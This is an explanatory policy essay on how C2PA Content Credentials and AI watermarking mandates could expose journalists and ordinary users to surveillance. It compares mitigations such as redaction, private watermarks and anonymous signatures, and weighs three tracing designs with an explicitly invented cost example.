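The most detailed account of how Content Credentials could expose people is WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026. It explores the dangers through seven stories about people whom the technology harms. According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, a separate technical paper supports the stories. WITNESS also says that about thirty experts reviewed the report. The group supports marking and commented on drafts of the EU's Code. In August 2026 it backed SB 1000, a Californian bill on AI transparency, subject to one amendment (WITNESS, 2026).

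The stories are fictional. They illustrate what the technology would allow, but they provide no evidence of how often it happens. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes five of them:

- A documentary filmmaker sends a clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file contains her name.
- A government passes a law against disinformation, then uses its provenance requirements to find a reporter who exposed official wrongdoing.
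- A local newsroom works through a foreign partner to hide its part in an investigation, and the marks reveal it.
- An anonymous video maker takes care to conceal his identity, but his files give it away.
- A human rights organisation removes personal details from footage of war crimes, and a hostile state still works out who filmed it.

Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, gives the example of someone who misses out on a role because they had checked online content that the government disliked.

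When the filmmaker installed her editing software, it asked for her name, email address and country. By default, the software then attached her account details to every file she exported, and the option to stop this was in an advanced menu she had never opened. She hadn't used AI, and no AI marking law required her name. Leaving account details out by default would have protected her.

The human rights organisation's footage contained no names, but the record showed which software had signed the file. The organisation also used that software to sign its public archive in its own name. Few other people in the region used it, so the state could connect the footage to the organisation and then to its known field staff. WITNESS warns that places, times and device details collected from months of published work could identify people in the same way.

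This kind of inference already works with other data. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes a Belgian journalist who got just two weeks of phone-location records from a data broker for free. He and his colleagues could identify people in the records, and he could see where a fellow journalist had been.

Checking a file can also create a record of the reader. Some tools verify a credential by contacting an outside server, which may record the reader's IP address, approximate location and the time. Signing a file can create a similar record. Techdirt quotes WITNESS's complaint that the standard gives people no way to refuse this logging and doesn't require anyone to tell them about it. A tool could avoid much of this logging by checking signatures on the reader's own device.

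WITNESS groups the dangers into misuse by regulators, capture of the system's architecture, and mistakes in implementation. A government could require journalists to register before their files carried valid credentials, without changing the technical standard. WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term risk is that a well-meaning regulator will make the standard compulsory without understanding how it handles identity.

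This matters for AI laws even though most of the stories involve cameras and editing software. Neither the EU nor California requires C2PA by name, but it is the leading way to comply, according to the newsletter AI Frontiers. A law meant for AI pictures can therefore spread software that also names photographers. *Provenance Without Surveillance*, by three Meta employees (Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi, 2026), points out that the risk varies with the content. A fully AI-generated picture has no camera or location to disclose, while a family photo retouched with AI may have both.

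Most content carries no provenance information for now, as Castellanos and Santos of WITNESS acknowledge in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (2026). This makes mass surveillance through Content Credentials harder, but it also makes the few people who use them easier to single out, which was the human rights organisation's problem.

### Optional names and incomplete deletion

Kaye and Dixon (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. They studied the standard's technical specifications, followed its developers' public discussions and interviewed people who had worked on it. They found real privacy protections, but C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, can't force companies to use them.

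The first full version of the standard, in 2022, already let people sign anonymously or under a pseudonym and delete sensitive details, according to WITNESS (2022). In January 2024 the coalition removed named people and organisations from the core standard. A month later a separate group began work on an optional way to add them. Under one method, an intermediary collects proof of someone's identity, for example from a social network or a company that checks identity documents. When that person makes a picture, the intermediary issues a credential that ties their name to that file.

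An artist who wants credit for a picture may welcome this. But the same system can accept government identity documents, and a law could make the optional name compulsory. The coalition's own assessment of possible harms, which Kaye and Dixon quote, warns that governments could use certificates issued to citizens to persecute journalists. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* also lists the misuse of stored records to track content and restrict political speech.

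Deletion, which the standard calls redaction, is useful but incomplete. A photographer can remove the location from a record and keep the camera details, but she can't remove the history of edits, such as crops and colour changes. The signed record must also disclose the deletion, and it will usually show what type of information is missing.

Copies are a bigger problem because the watermark or fingerprint search that recovers a lost record might find an older version, from before the photographer deleted her location. Earlier guidance from C2PA suggests that creators might keep a detailed record and publish a shorter one, which protects them from curious readers but not from police who seize their computer.

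The coalition's guidance also tells companies to get a creator's clear consent before collecting data. Kaye and Dixon note that the coalition can't enforce this. Consent may not be entirely free either, because missing information can make a file look less trustworthy. If social networks and newspapers come to favour files with full records, a photographer may have to choose between staying anonymous and having people believe her pictures.

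### Limits on tracing, and how they fail

The simplest limit is to keep personal data out of the mark. WITNESS (2026) wanted the EU's Code to allow user-related data only where strictly necessary. But an anonymous serial number can still be traced to a person if the company keeps a log linking numbers to users, and technical details can identify someone when combined. Muffett, in *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn’t work*, made this objection to a draft of California's AB 853, which treated device and system information as harmless unless someone could reasonably associate it with a user. The draft's definition of personal data also excluded anything inside a digital signature, although a signature's certificate can identify the signer.

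Hidden account codes are harder to rule out because users can't see them. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), which presents one such watermark for text, warns that users may be unable to find out what a company has embedded or who can read it. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends encrypting or anonymising such codes. Encryption would stop strangers from reading them, but the company could still do so, as could a government with the power to make the company decrypt them.

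Han and Hashimoto propose a more radical solution, a watermark that can measure how much text comes from AI but reveals little about any single text. A secret key sorts every possible answer into a green group or a red group. The software generates an answer and returns it if it is green. If it is red, the software returns it with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise tries again. The setting ε controls privacy because it limits how much the watermark can change the odds of any particular answer, which becomes at most e^ε times more or less likely than it would be without the watermark.

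With ε = 1, the software returns about 37% of the red answers it generates. If half of the model's answers would normally be green, the marked share is:

Green answers = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 73%

One green text proves very little, since half of unmarked texts are green too. But if a university examines 10,000 essays and 10% are marked, about 5,230 will be green, compared with about 5,000 if none were marked. Chance typically shifts that count by only about 50. In one of Han and Hashimoto's tests at this setting, the estimated share of marked text was typically off by about 4 percentage points. With 100 essays and a weaker privacy setting (ε = 2), the typical error was about 11 points.

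The privacy guarantee covers only one text at a time. If someone collects a hundred essays by the same student and 73 are green, that is strong evidence of AI use. The watermark also doesn't help find an offender, so it suits a government that wants to measure AI use rather than trace people.

An independent auditor could check that a company uses the same watermark key for everyone, which Anthropic's users currently have to take on trust. But the company could introduce separate keys a week after the audit, so auditors would need repeated access, including to the software that assigns keys. They would also have to check the logs, because a company that stores every conversation could use those records to trace text to a user even if everyone shares a key.

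The bodies that vouch for keys can fail too. Hypha's *Who took this photo?* describes how, in 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. They obtained fraudulent certificates that let them impersonate Google and spy on Iranians. Governments or companies may also gain control of such a body legally. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), a design for checking photographs, tries to prevent this by limiting how much of the system any one owner can control and by spreading the system across several countries.

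**Short retention.** Deleting records early is the most dependable limit on surveillance, because nobody can steal, sell or demand a record that no longer exists. Its most obvious drawback is that a victim who discovers a fake picture late may find the log gone. Police can ask a company to preserve an account's records, but only once they know which account they want.

A retention limit can also fail unnoticed if copies survive in backups or another department. Even *Semantic Non-Assembly*, which stores only hashes and approximate times, has an optional search feature that keeps a list linking submissions to records. A legislature can also require longer storage.

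**Court orders.** Requiring a judge's approval adds an independent check before police see anything. Mexico's 2021 law lacked this check. The protection depends on what judges will approve. The ChatGPT warrant was narrow, but if police can search a log for one user's prompt, they could also search it for everyone who asked about a particular protest. A law could prohibit such searches or require police to show that only a few accounts are likely to match.

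Requiring a court order also doesn't stop a hacker, a dishonest employee or a government that controls its judges. And a user who never hears about an order can't challenge it.

Regularly published request counts would at least show whether the use of tracing is growing, which outsiders could not tell with printer dots. OpenAI's counts do this, but a single request might cover one account or thousands. More useful figures would include the number of people affected, the offences involved, and how often police learned something new from the company's data.

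**Signatures without names.** A news agency may want to prove that one of its photographers took a picture without being able to say which one, so that no government can force it to tell. Paquin, in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four ways to protect someone who signs a file:

| Way of signing | Can readers connect two files by the same signer? | Can the certificate's issuer recognise the signer? | Does the current standard allow it? |
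|---|---|---|---|
| One self-made certificate, under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unlinkable signature, which reveals only chosen facts | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly |

Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new certificate for every file. With a zero-knowledge proof, the photographer signs normally, then replaces the signature with mathematical evidence that a trusted agency certified the signer, without revealing which certificate was used. Paquin has built prototypes of this method and of the unlinkable signature, but existing checking software can't read files anonymised with the zero-knowledge method.

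The protection is weaker when the group is small. If an agency has two photographers in a city and one was on holiday, the signature identifies the other. The picture itself may also show where the photographer was standing. The method also blocks tracing for good purposes. If a member of the group signs a fake, neither the agency nor a court can find out who did it.

### Three designs compared

Suppose one company runs a popular image generator, and a government is choosing between three designs:

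- **Provider mark.** Every picture carries the company's name. The company keeps users' contact details but no record of who made which picture.
- **Account code.** Every picture carries a hidden code, and the company keeps a list matching codes to accounts. It doesn't keep the pictures.
- **Verified identity and logs.** Users show an identity document, and the company keeps their requests and pictures for a year.

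All the following inputs are invented:

- Police receive 1,000 harmful pictures a year, each by a different offender. Half of the offenders used this company's generator and half used open models at home.
- Police can read the mark on 40% of the company's pictures. If the company keeps copies, it can recognise 70% of its pictures, with or without a mark.
- When a harmful picture leads to an account, the account names the right person 50% of the time with ordinary sign-up details and 80% of the time with verified identity.
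- Police would have found 30% of the correctly named offenders anyway.
- The company has 10 million ordinary users, and 2 million of them publish pictures.
- Each year there is a 1% chance that hackers steal everything the company holds. The damage is €1 per user for contact details, another €10 for each user whose published pictures the thieves can link to an account, and €50 per user in total for identity documents and private logs.

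| | Provider mark | Account code | Verified identity and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures traced to the company | 200 | 200 | 350 |
| Offenders correctly named | 0 | 100 | 280 |
| Of these, offenders police would have missed | 0 | 70 | 196 |
| Traces to a wrong or unusable name | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Ordinary users whose pictures lead to their account | 0 | 2 million | 10 million |
| Damage if the records leak | €10 million | €30 million | €500 million |
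| Average leak damage per year | €0.1 million | €0.3 million | €5 million |

Verified identity finds the most offenders but also exposes the most people. Compared with account codes, it finds 126 more offenders a year and adds an average of €4.7 million in damage from leaks, or about €37,000 per extra offender. That might be a reasonable price for finding people who make child abuse images, but not for finding teenagers who make insulting cartoons. The figure also excludes the cost of identity checks and any effect on lawful speech.

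A regulator can trace content to the company as often with the provider mark as with the account code, although the provider mark doesn't identify offenders. A government that mainly wants to supervise AI companies would gain nothing from the account code in this example.

Changing one assumption at a time alters the number of additional offenders found:

| Changed assumption | Provider mark | Account code | Verified identity and logs |
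|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 196 |
| Police can read only 10% of marks | 0 | 18 | 196 |
| Identity checks drive 400 of the company's 500 offenders to open models | 0 | 70 | 39 |
| Police would have found 90% of named offenders anyway | 0 | 10 | 28 |
| The provider-mark company also keeps logs for 30 days | 35 | 70 | 196 |

The ranking depends most on displacement. If identity checks drove away more than about 320 of the 500 offenders, verified identity would find fewer offenders than account codes while still exposing all 10 million ordinary users. That is plausible, because a determined person could switch to an open model in an afternoon.

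Fragile marks weaken the account code most because it depends on them entirely. If 10% of marks were readable, it would identify 18 additional offenders while leaving up to 2 million ordinary users traceable. Better conventional police work would reduce the value of both designs that identify users, but wouldn't change their ranking.

The last row is closest to how many AI services work today, since companies often keep logs for a short time to detect abuse. It assumes that half of the harmful pictures reach police within 30 days and that the company can match them to its logs. Police would find half as many additional offenders with this design as with the account code. The logs would expose everyone who had used the generator in the past month, including people who never published anything. Their exposure would end when the company deleted the logs, whereas an account code stays in a published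 picture for as long as the picture exists, though the company could break the link between the code and the account by deleting its list.

Counting exposed users gives each the same weight, which makes sense only where being traceable is rarely dangerous. In a country that jails people for political cartoons, the account code could be almost as dangerous to cartoonists as verified identity, because the pictures they publish are the ones the government wants to trace.
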